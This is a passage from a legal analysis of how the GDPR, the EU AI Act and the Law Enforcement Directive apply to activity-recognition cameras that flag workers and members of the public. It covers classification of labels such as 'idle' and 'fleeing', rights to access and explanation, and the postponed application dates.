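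The picker can act on the italic part if she was holding a scanner. If her hands were empty, her best argument is in the sentence about the conveyor, but it is doubtful whether Article 15 obliges the employer to include that sentence. The CJEU defined the logic involved as the way the controller uses personal data by automated means, and a check that nobody made is hard to fit into that definition. An employer could leave the sentence out and still have a good claim to have complied, and she would then have to notice for herself that the software ignored the belt.

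### Why the recording may matter more

The right to a copy of one's personal data doesn't depend on Article 22, so it applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. The picker can therefore ask for the recording even if her supervisor reviewed the alert carefully. She can also ask for the label and the score, because the CJEU treated CK's credit profile as data that CK could obtain under the ordinary right of access.

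With the recording, she could point to the stopped belt, or to the black scanner against her black gloves. She could show it to a union representative or a judge, who would not need to understand the model. It would also help her get a false record corrected or claim compensation. The CJEU regards access as a precondition for exercising these rights.

A copy of a video may also show other people, and it must not adversely affect their rights. The CJEU has said that this shouldn't lead to a refusal of all information, and that controllers should look for a way to share the data that respects everyone's rights. For video, the obvious way is to blur the other people. That would usually be enough, but if a worker's best evidence is that a mechanic was repairing the conveyor, blurring the mechanic could hide it. By analogy with the rule on secrets, the employer should then give the unblurred version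 to the authority or court, which can decide what the worker may see.

The more serious problem is timing. The GDPR allows controllers to keep data only as long as they need them, and the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video call for a stronger justification when footage is kept beyond 72 hours. A controller normally has a month to answer a request, and by then the system may have lawfully deleted the recording, or it may have stored only the label in the first place. The picker should therefore ask at once and say that she needs the clip for a legal claim, because Article 18 then lets her demand that the employer keep it after he no longer needs it. She can only do that if the warning mentions a camera or she guesses that one was used.

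Wery's *Droit d'accès* (2026) reports that the CJEU recently accepted that even a single access request can be an abuse of the right. This should pose little risk to a worker who requests a recording in order to challenge a warning, because she is using the right for its intended purpose. If she complains to a data protection authority, she can in principle request her data from it too, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *EuGH*. This may help if her employer has sent the recording to the authority and deleted his own copy.

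## Does the EU AI Act treat activity recognition as biometric, high-risk or banned?

The EU AI Act does not name activity recognition in either its short list of banned practices or its longer list of high-risk uses, which is mainly in Annex III. Its classification depends on which label the software gives and who is using it, so software that labels people as "running" can be classified differently from software that labels them as "fleeing". Most of the duties of notice and explanation depend on a system being classed as high-risk. The Act classifies systems by what their provider intends them to do, before they have flagged anyone, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies to what happened to one person after an alert.

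Two sets of European Commission guidelines help with the borderline cases. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cover the bans, most of which have applied since 2 February 2025. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026, cover the high-risk list. *Draft high risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

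The Commission's draft guidelines aren't binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means. National supervisory authorities will probably still follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law after the draft came out, did not change the definitions of biometric systems or the exemption from the high-risk class, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

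### When a movement is biometric data

The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing and relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text). The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive also require that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The European Commission says the AI Act omits this requirement because the Act also covers systems that use such data for purposes other than identification.

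Suppose the forecourt camera records three seconds of the runner's joints as a stick figure, too little to tell him from other men of his build. That recording is not biometric data under the GDPR, but it probably is under the AI Act, because software has processed the picture to extract how he moves. The Commission's draft lists gait and gestures among behavioural characteristics, and treats systems that infer emotions from posture or movement as relying on biometric data.

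Skeleton data is only probably biometric, because the draft also contains an example that points the other way. In the Commission's view, police software that follows a suspect by clothing colour and "body outline" does not extract biometric features. A skeleton reveals more than an outline but less than a gait profile, and the draft doesn't specify how to classify it. A supplier would find it hard to argue that a stick figure isn't personal data when the video plays beside it in the control room and a patrol can approach the person.

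Under the AI Act, classifying data as biometric matters only because the Act sets separate rules for three kinds of system that depend on biometric data.

### Identifying, categorising and inferring emotions

A remote biometric identification system identifies people, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Activity recognition makes no such comparison. But if the police follow a flagged man from camera to camera, tracking his red scarf isn't biometric, while tracking his face or gait may be identification, because the European Commission accepts that a template made from a single picture of a suspect could serve as the database.

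Biometric categorisation assigns people to categories using their biometric data. The Act bans it when the aim is to infer a person's race, religion or other convictions, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Categorisation by other sensitive attributes, such as health, is high-risk. "Running" and "idle" are not sensitive attributes, but some movement labels come close. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is software that analyses patients' gait and sorts them by the stage of a disease. An employer that used cameras to list pickers who limp would be doing something similar.

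The most important category here is emotion recognition, which the Act defines as identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Including intentions extends the definition to much of what police want to know, including the question that Marx told Berlin's parliament nobody had solved. The Commission says both words should be read broadly, so a supplier can't escape the definition by saying that its software detects an angry attitude rather than anger.

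Recital 18, in the Act's preamble, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition. It also excludes the "mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", unless the software uses them to identify or infer emotions. For example, a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile is not recognising emotions unless it uses the smiles to work out which newsreaders are happy.

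The Willesden Green trial treated raised arms as a sign of aggression. Under the EU AI Act, detecting raised arms would not by itself count as emotion recognition, but inferring aggression from them could.

"Fleeing" is harder to classify. Recital 18 excludes readily apparent movements unless software uses them to infer emotions. It doesn't mention intentions at that point, but the Commission's draft adds them. A supplier could argue from the recital alone that running remains a readily apparent movement whatever the software concludes about the man's intentions. I think the draft is right, because the definition in the binding text includes intentions and a recital can't remove them.

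### Three bans that could apply

The Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025). According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the 2025 guidelines also apply the ban to recruitment and probation, and one of their examples is inferring emotions from the way someone types. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data (Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025)), so it does not cover software that guesses a worker's mood from the wording of her emails.

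A warehouse camera that labelled the picker "agitated" from her posture would therefore be illegal even if a supervisor reviewed every alert, because the ban makes no exception for human review. The safety exception might cover a camera that detects panic in a crane operator and stops the crane. It would not cover the same camera if the employer had installed it to identify bad-tempered operators. A system that qualifies for the exception is still high-risk.

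The ban's wording covers only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition also covers intentions. On that wording, software that inferred from a worker's movements that he meant to steal would count as emotion recognition but would not be banned.

A second ban prohibits using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing an offence based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour or movements. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

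That exception would not help the police in the runner's case, because the alert came first and they had no other facts about him. But the ban concerns the risk that someone will commit a crime, so it probably doesn't cover the label "fleeing", which suggests that he already has. The ban comes closer to covering software that treats people who linger near a shop as likely thieves. The European Commission gives a similar example from border control, where tools that predict "criminal intent" from someone's gaze or speech may fall under the ban.

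The third ban restricts live identification by the police. They may not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

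National law must also permit live face recognition, and a judge or an independent authority must authorise each use. In urgent cases the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. An alert that someone is running would not meet any of these conditions. The ban would affect the runner only if the police passed his picture on to live face recognition.

### The high-risk list at work

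Point 4 of Annex III covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission reads "monitor and evaluate" as alternatives, so systematic monitoring is enough even if it never affects pay or hours. Performance includes output speed, and behaviour includes punctuality and keeping to workplace rules. The picker's camera is clearly covered because it reports to her supervisor whether she is working.

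The draft leaves out two kinds of system. The first is software that an employer uses exclusively for medical or safety reasons, or to protect property. If a European plant used cameras like Nissan's in Mississippi only to protect workers' backs, they would be outside point 4. But Nissan also compares each job with its golden cycle, and once managers use that comparison to judge how individuals work, the purpose is no longer exclusively safety.

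The second is software that supports workers and reports problems only to them. A lorry cab camera that beeps when the driver looks at his phone would qualify, unless it also alerted the office.

Leaving out the protection of property is more doubtful. A camera that watches for theft by staff checks whether they follow the rules, which the draft elsewhere classes as behaviour. It would also flag honest people who put a scanner in a pocket. The Commission does not explain why a worker flagged for theft needs less protection than one flagged for idling.

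The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A factory that buys a posture camera for safety and then uses it to find idle workers changes that purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. The original supplier must then normally provide documentation and technical help, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

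### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system from high-risk status if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has finished, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepares for a human assessment. The provider judges this itself, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A supervisory authority can overrule the provider and impose a penalty.

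Suppliers of software that watches a picker and labels her idle can't use the fourth option by arguing that the alert only prepares the supervisor's final decision. The European Commission rejects that argument in general terms, because adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's class, and software that produces a specific evaluation of a case plays too large a part to count as preparatory. The exemption can cover a system that collects attendance records from a timekeeping application and arranges them in a monthly report.

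The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, and the definition of profiling includes evaluating performance at work. According to the draft, merely sorting people by age or height need not be profiling, because it involves no assessment or prediction. Labelling a worker "standing" might also not count as profiling if nobody used the label to judge her, but labelling her "idle" already judges her work.

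### The high-risk list for police

Point 6 of Annex III lists five police uses: assessing the risk that someone will become a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend when this is not based on profiling alone, and profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. Activity recognition fits naturally only under the last.

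The European Commission's draft lists police systems that would generally not be high-risk, including those that detect unusual movements "such as running, raised arms, a fighting stance", live or in recordings. The stated reason is that such software detects whether behaviour might be unlawful and doesn't identify a person. Systems that detect weapons or suspicious parcels are also on the list, so much of what France tried at the Olympics would not be high-risk either.

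The reason is weak, because profiling doesn't require knowing a person's name and its definition includes analysing behaviour. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. If the Dutch data protection authority is right that software profiles everyone it assesses, a system that checks everyone on a square for signs of fighting is profiling them to detect crimes, which makes it high-risk under point 6. The draft's position would then hold only if spotting an action doesn't evaluate anything about the person, which is plausible for a raised fist but less so for "fleeing".

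Another passage in the same draft is hard to reconcile with the list. Its examples of high-risk emotion recognition include police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture", using gait, posture, movement and facial analysis to assess whether someone is likely to start a fight. Yet a fighting stance falls outside the category. One possible explanation is that detecting a fighting stance identifies a position of the body, while flagging an aggressive posture involves inferring anger and predicting what the person will do. But a supplier could train one model on one set of videos and sell it under either description.

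### Five labels, two users

The table assumes that the software works from people's movements. "Disputed" marks the cells where the Act and the draft guidelines can be read in two ways. The table does not reflect the argument that all labelling by police is profiling, which would make the whole police column high-risk.

| Label | Police, watching the public | Employer, watching staff |
|---|---|---|
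| Running | Outside. The draft names running as a movement that police software may detect without being high-risk. | High-risk under point 4 if it monitors conduct, such as breaches of a no-running rule. Outside if used only for safety. |
| Fleeing | Disputed. High-risk if it infers an intention (point 1) or profiles a suspect (point 6). Outside if it is only an unusual movement. | Disputed. High-risk as an inferred intention (point 1). Also high-risk as monitoring (point 4), unless it serves only to protect property. |
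| Agitated | High-risk as emotion recognition (point 1). The ban covers only work and education. | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons, and then high-risk (point 1). |
| Idle | Outside if it means standing still. Disputed if it means loitering, which implies a view of the person's purpose. | High-risk (point 4). It evaluates performance, so the exemption is not available. |
| Tired | Outside. Fatigue is a physical state under Recital 18. | Disputed. Outside if used only for safety, high-risk if it counts in appraisals, and banned if what it really detects is a mood. |

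The employer's "tired" cell is disputed because tiredness can look like an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the line between emotions and pain or fatigue is thin, since all of them show in the face and body. A picker who moves slowly with her head down may be exhausted, sad or bored. Software that labels her "tired" has not measured which, so an employer could unknowingly be detecting mood while calling it fatigue detection, which is lawful. Before trusting the label, a supervisory authority would have to look at the videos used to train the software to recognise tiredness. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, likewise advises care over whether an inferred state is an emotion or intention.

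### A police system outside every category

Suppose a police force buys software for a city square that can produce only the labels "hitting", "kicking", "running" and "person on the ground". It doesn't compare people with a database, so it isn't remote biometric identification. None of its labels is a sensitive attribute, so it isn't biometric categorisation. The movements are readily apparent and the software doesn't infer emotions or intentions, so it isn't emotion recognition. It detects what is happening and doesn't predict crime. Point 4 concerns workers, and under the draft guidelines point 6 doesn't apply either.

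Mannheim's software might still be high-risk under point 5 of Annex III, on essential services. That point covers systems that providers intend for dispatching emergency first response services, including the police, or for setting priorities among calls for them. One could call the software a dispatch system because its alerts show the patrol where to go, and the officer's involvement wouldn't change its class. One could reply, in line with Müller's comparison with an emergency caller, that the software only notices an incident and the officer does the dispatching. That reply seems stronger for a plain alert than for software that ranks alerts by urgency or decides between a patrol and an ambulance.

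If the route fails, the software at Kottbusser Tor is probably outside the high-risk class as long as it is used to detect violence and falls, which the police say is its main purpose. This might change depending on what the software infers when it uses the whole picture to judge context. By contrast, the system in Berlin's tender for public buildings would have to judge people's reasons to label them as "walking around for no reason", which is difficult without inferring an intention.

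This result makes some sense, since Müller's team keeps interpretation out of its system and the Act puts heavier duties on suppliers who don't. But the narrow systems also make mistakes, such as taking a hug for choking, and those mistakes also send patrols to people. A system isn't lawful just because the Act doesn't address it. Data protection law and police law still apply, and Berlin had to change its police act before it could switch the cameras on.

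The runner's case may depend on one word in the software's settings. If the alert read "fleeing", he has a good argument that the system was high-risk. If it read "running", the officer inferred that he was fleeing, perhaps because an alert in a police control room suggests it, and the system was probably outside the high-risk class. But advertising and sales material also count towards the intended purpose, so a supplier that promises the police to find people who are running away can't avoid the high-risk class by labelling the alert "running".

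## What notice and explanation does the AI Act promise, and from when?

If an employer uses high-risk software to evaluate staff, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a worker to an explanation even when a supervisor made the final decision. This matters to the picker because a supervisor reviewed her warning, so Article 22 of the GDPR might not cover it. But in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems without mentioning Article 86, so it is unclear whether she can use the right today.

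### Article 86, phrase by phrase

The right belongs to "any affected person" subject to a decision that has a legal effect on her or, as under Article 22, affects her to a similar degree. She must also consider this effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, conclude that her own view of the harm therefore counts. A written warning should qualify because it can lead to dismissal, but it is less certain that losing the better shifts would. Lawyers disagree about whether purely financial harm is enough, and the final text leaves out the "socio-economic well-being" that the European Parliament had wanted to include.

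The picker has to ask the deployer for an explanation, which here means her employer, not the company that made the software. The deployer and the employer can be different companies if a security firm runs the cameras and passes on the alerts. Hospes and colleagues discuss the same problem with credit agencies and think that people can probably use the right against the agency, because producing a score is itself a kind of decision. By that reasoning, the picker could ask the security firm, but the firm could hardly tell her what her employer did with the alert.

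Article 86 covers only software that is high-risk under Annex III, excluding point 2 of that list, on critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. AlgoSoc's opinion article *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) warns that a supplier who wrongly exempts its own product as a minor tool also deprives people of the explanation. Suppliers can't claim that exemption for software that labels a picker idle. A police system that detects only hitting and kicking is probably not high-risk, in which case the people it flags have no rights under Article 86.

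The deployer must have taken the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. This is the main difference from Article 22, which requires a decision based solely on automated processing. How much the software has to contribute is disputed. Recital 171, in the Act's preamble, describes a decision based "mainly" on the output. Hospes and colleagues disregard that word because a recital can't override the binding text, and they count any significant influence on the outcome as enough. But "mainly" may explain the text rather than contradict it, and they rely on the same recital to argue that only harmful effects count. Even BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, describes it as covering decisions based mainly on the output in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

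The supervisor who watched all eleven minutes could say that he relied on the video, not the label. The picker could reply that he would never have opened the clip without the alert, and that he had read "not working" before he saw her standing there. She would probably win if significant influence is enough, but might lose if the decision has to rest mainly on the output. If her employer says that the supervisor took the alert seriously but had the last word, he may escape Article 22, but not Article 86. To escape both, he has to show that the label hardly mattered, which is hard to reconcile with buying the software.

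### What the employer has to tell her

The deployer owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. The first is the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure. According to Hospes and colleagues, this means the stage at which the software was used, its purpose, how much of the decision it determined, how far people could correct it, and whether and how they did so in the individual case.

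The other is the "main elements of the decision taken", and lawyers disagree about what these are. Hospes and colleagues include the factors behind the decision, their weights, the data and the likely consequences for the person. They cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who doubts that deployers generally have to say which input features counted most, except where those features are among the main elements. The drafting history gives his view a little support, since Parliament's version would have required the "main parameters" and the "related input data", and the final text mentions neither. Hospes and colleagues reply that "elements" is a broader word than "parameters", and that nobody can contest a decision without knowing what data it rested on. BEUC adds that the GDPR also uses the word "meaningful", so the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should carry over. The CJEU may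 well agree, since it interpreted the GDPR in light of the information's purpose.

In the version where the supervisor watched the clip, a good answer to the picker might read:

> Software labelled you as not working from 10:14 to 10:25 on 3 March and sent your supervisor an alert. He watched the whole clip and agreed, but he did not speak to you or look at the repair log. He can dismiss alerts and sometimes does. We warned you because you stood beside the conveyor for eleven minutes without handling any goods, and our rules do not allow unannounced breaks of more than five minutes.

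The first three sentences describe the role of the software, and the fourth gives the main elements of the decision. The last sentence would help her most, and an employer would most like to omit it. On Hospes and colleagues' reading, the employer must include it because it describes how the supervisor used his freedom to disagree. A court might find it enough to say that a supervisor reviewed the alert. Even so, she is in a better position than under Article 15 of the GDPR, which may not entitle her to any explanation once a person has decided.

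The employer might also enclose an algorithm-generated explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each such explanation come with a card, a short document that sets out its limitations. For example, if the supplier's heat maps favour early frames, the employer could learn this from the card before he sends one to the picker.

Article 86 sets no deadline, form or fee for explanations. Hospes and colleagues recommend borrowing the GDPR's rules, under which the employer must normally answer within a month and free of charge. BEUC wants deployers who refuse an explanation to state their reasons within a short, fixed time.

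### Two exceptions

Article 86(2) allows exceptions under EU law, or under national law that complies with EU law. A state could use this to protect a police investigation, so the runner is more likely than the picker to face an exception.

Article 86(3) limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it. BEUC concludes that Article 86 does not apply if a person can get an explanation under the GDPR. Hospes and colleagues think both rights can apply, because they differ in their conditions and in what the person learns. Parliament's draft stated that the right was independent of the GDPR, and the replacement of that statement with the present wording counts against their view. But the present wording includes "to the extent", which suggests that Article 86 fills whatever gap the GDPR leaves.

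If the supervisor forwarded the alert unread, Article 15 of the GDPR already entitles the picker to an explanation of the system's logic, and Article 86 of the AI Act would add only an account of what people did. If he watched the clip, Article 86 may be her only right to an explanation. She can cite both articles in one letter and leave her employer to work out which applies.

### An explanation, but no new decision

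Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to have the decision changed. Unlike the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't let the picker demand that another person review her case, or that her employer hear her account of the conveyor. Recital 171 describes the explanation as a basis for exercising other rights, so she needs another law, usually employment law, to get the warning withdrawn.

She can also complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. BEUC wants people to ask for an explanation first and complain if it suggests a breach. The authority can act against the employer or the supplier, but its powers concern AI systems, and it can't cancel a warning.

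In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 99 sets fines for deployers that breach Article 26 at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Article 99 doesn't list Article 86, so each member state decides what penalty an employer risks by ignoring the picker's request. AlgoSoc suggests that applying to a court under national law for the technical documentation, logs and instructions might sometimes be easier than arguing that Article 86 applies.

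### Duties that don't depend on a request

Employers must understand a system before they can explain it, so Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems in a way that lets deployers interpret the output. Providers must also supply instructions for use that state the expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. For activity recognition, the instructions should therefore tell the employer how well the system works with night-time footage, high camera angles and wheelchair users. They must describe technical means of explaining the output only "where applicable", so the Act does not oblige providers to build in an explanation. The instructions go to the employer, and the Act gives workers no right to see them.

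Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per alert. Giving a supervisor the power to dismiss alerts but only ten seconds to look at each one might satisfy the wording, though the picker could argue that the supervisor lacked the necessary support.

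The picker and the runner may both be unaware that software was involved. Two duties of notice would solve this problem. Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Recital 93 adds that the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions and the right to an explanation. Hospes and colleagues think the deployer should mention that right in the decision itself at the latest. If courts agree, the warning letter would have to mention both the camera and the right to an explanation under Article 86.

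For police systems, Article 26(11) refers to Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive instead. The runner therefore depends on police data protection law to learn that software flagged him.

Deployers must also keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A log might show that the system sent an alert at 10:25 and that someone clicked "confirm" four seconds later, which would be strong evidence that nobody watched eleven minutes of video before the alert was confirmed. The log need not contain the video, and it would not show whether the belt was moving.

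Before using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if harm occurs, including how to complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. This duty applies to a police force with a high-risk system but not to an ordinary warehouse company. The Digital Omnibus on AI now lets deployers refer to, or copy from, their impact assessment under data protection law. This saves work, but a force could end up describing how it secures its footage in more detail than how someone can challenge a stop.

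### The dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed those rules because, according to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
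| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the one on inferring emotions at work |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including Article 50 on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on certain AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for systems listed in Annex III |
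| 2 August 2028 | The same sections for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27 now start to apply in December 2027. A narrower duty in Article 50 already requires deployers of emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, so a company whose camera detects panic in crane operators has to inform them. The duty has an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime, which will usually cover the police.

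### Does Article 86 already apply?

The wording of Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, favours the view that the Article 86 right has applied since 2 August 2026. Its list of postponed provisions covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Recital 40 of the amending law, which explains the delay, mentions only the same three sections. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also reports that the general date is unchanged for provisions without their own date. *Article 86*, a page in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial guide to the Act, still gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date in October. The Austrian Sozialministerium's consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gives the same date but predates the postponement.

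The opposing argument is that the right formally exists but has nothing to apply to. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed Section 1, which includes the Article 6 rules that determine which systems are high-risk. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a commentary by the law firm William Fry, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also treat the classification rule for Annex III as postponed to December 2027.

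The picker could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that software for monitoring workers is on that list regardless of when Article 6 takes effect. But Article 6 also contains the exemption for minor tasks. If the list applied without that exemption, employers would, oddly, owe explanations in 2026 for minor tools that will become exempt in 2027. A practical objection is that, as Hospes and colleagues point out, a deployer can't explain a system unless the supplier has made it transparent, and suppliers don't have to do that until Article 13 applies.

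Official sources don't settle when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't name it among the rules that started in August 2026, but the timeline is only a summary. The European Commission's *Article 86*, an online version of the current text, gives no starting date. Hospes and colleagues note that a first reference to the CJEU about Article 86, in *Yettel Bulgaria*, was made in November 2024, before the right could have applied on either view.

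The argument that the right has no effect for now is stronger, because under it nobody has to apply the high-risk list without the rules that go with it. But a court could disagree, and the picker loses nothing by mentioning Article 86 in her GDPR request.

### Systems already on the market

Even after December 2027, many deployers will not have to comply. Under Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers such as the picker's employer, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The Act's bans apply regardless of such changes.

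The grace period applies to a type and model of system, not to each individual copy. If a supplier sells the first copy of its idling-detection software in November 2027, a warehouse that installs the same software unchanged in 2029 also benefits, according to Recital 39 of the amending law. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch products before the deadline and avoid changing the design afterwards.

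Suppliers of activity recognition systems may find it difficult to leave the design unchanged, because they retrain their models as they collect new examples. A new model that detects new kinds of behaviour would probably be a significant change, while redrawing a zone or raising a threshold on one camera probably wouldn't be. Cases in between, such as a retrained model with the same labels, could be disputed for years.

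A deployer could also rely on Article 111 today to argue that the Article 86 right does not yet cover older systems, even if that right started in August 2026. Article 111 exempts operators of those systems from "this Regulation", which would include Article 86. Taken literally, though, the same words would suspend the Article 50 notice for older emotion recognition systems, but the Commission lists Article 50 as already applying. A court might therefore limit the grace period to the high-risk requirements. Recital 39 gives some support for that, since it is mainly about providers and certification.

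Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Private employers have no such deadline, so a warehouse could in principle use an unchanged system for decades without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

### The runner and the picker, today and in 2028

The table assumes that Article 86 has no effect before December 2027 and that the grace period covers it.

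| | December 2026 | 2028, new or redesigned system | 2028, older system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picker, labelled "idle" | No notice or explanation under the AI Act | Notice before use, notice that the system assists in decisions about her, and an explanation on request | Nothing |
| Runner, labelled "fleeing" | Nothing | An explanation on request if the system is high-risk, unless an exception for police applies | Nothing until August 2030 |
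| Runner, labelled "running" | Nothing | Nothing, because the system is probably not high-risk | Nothing |

For now the picker has to rely on the GDPR and national employment law. In 2028 the AI Act could help her considerably, particularly if her supervisor watched the clip, but only if her employer's system is new enough. Two pickers doing the same job in neighbouring warehouses could have different rights because one company bought a later version of the software. To find out whether her employer's system is new enough, she can ask for the software's name and version and the date when the supplier first sold it.

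The runner's position depends first on the label and then on the date. If the software at Kottbusser Tor were high-risk and its design stayed the same, Berlin's police would have until August 2030 to comply. If it isn't high-risk, a man stopped there will have no right to an explanation under Article 86 even in 2030. In the best case for him, where the label is "fleeing" and the system is new, the police would have to tell him how the alert led to the stop. They could truthfully answer that the software flagged him for running and an officer watching the screen agreed. He would then know that software played a part, but he would need another law to obtain any remedy.

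## What can someone flagged by a police camera find out and challenge?

The runner's rights under the Law Enforcement Directive are weaker than the picker's on almost every point. Each member state must pass its own law to implement the directive, so he will normally rely on his country's data protection and police acts, and on the directive itself where those acts fall short of it.

### Article 11 and the right of access

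Article 11 is the directive's counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. It requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an "adverse legal effect" on a person or significantly affect the person, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards. The only safeguard the article names is the right to obtain human intervention, according to *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020) on the British government's legislation website. Article 22 also guarantees the right to put one's case and contest the decision. In the directive, those rights and the right to an explanation appear only in Recital 38 of the preamble.

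The runner will rarely get as far as arguing about safeguards, because an officer looked at the screen before sending the patrol. Even if the control room "draws strongly" on the software, as in the SCHUFA case, the two officers on the forecourt could see him for themselves.

Someone flagged by a police camera can use the right of access in Article 14 of the Law Enforcement Directive whether or not software made a decision about them. The police must tell them whether they process their data and, if so, provide the data, the purpose and legal basis, the recipients and the storage period. The police must also provide any available information about where the data came from, but not the logic involved in an automated decision, which the GDPR's right of access covers. If the police have recorded someone as "fleeing", that person can argue that the record originated with the software and that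 the police have to say so.

| | Picker, under the GDPR | Runner, under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone decided | Human intervention, a hearing and a right to contest | Human intervention, with the rest left to national law |
| Logic of the decision | On request | Not on the list |
| Form of access | A copy of the data | The data, for which Recital 43 accepts a full summary |
| Time to answer | Normally a month | "Without undue delay" |
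| Footage needed for a claim | She can demand that the employer keep it | The police must keep data they need as evidence |

The difference in the last row could decide the runner's case. The directive, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the police to restrict data instead of erasing them when the person disputes their accuracy and nobody can establish who is right, or when the data must be kept as evidence. Neither condition lets the runner order the police to save a clip just because he wants to sue. His best move is to dispute the label at once and ask the police to keep the recording until they have settled the dispute.

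It isn't obvious what he would be disputing, though, because the police could answer that the record is accurate if the software did label him as fleeing. Recital 30 gives them some support. It recognises that statements in legal proceedings may rest on subjective perception, and that accuracy then concerns whether somebody made the statement. But the recital is about what people perceive, and software doesn't perceive anything. If he loses that argument, he can still have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement that he was running for the 17.42 train and enclosing the ticket.

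### When the police refuse

Member states may let the police withhold data to protect investigations, public or national security, or the rights of others. When the police refuse a request, they must normally do so in writing and give reasons, but they may leave out the reasons if giving them would undermine the same aims. They must still record the reasons and show them to the data protection regulator on request.

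The runner's stop led to no investigation, so releasing a clip of him crossing a forecourt seems unlikely to endanger anything. The police would have a better case for withholding the threshold or the list of movements that trigger an alert, because people planning violence could use that information. A fair answer would therefore release the clip, the label and the time of the alert, even if the police withheld the threshold and the list.

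If the police refuse, the person flagged can ask the regulator to exercise his rights for him under Article 17. The regulator can see much more than he can, including the logs, the impact assessment and the force's register of data processing, which has to mention any profiling. The regulator must tell him at least that it has carried out the necessary checks and that he can go to court, but it need not tell him what it found.

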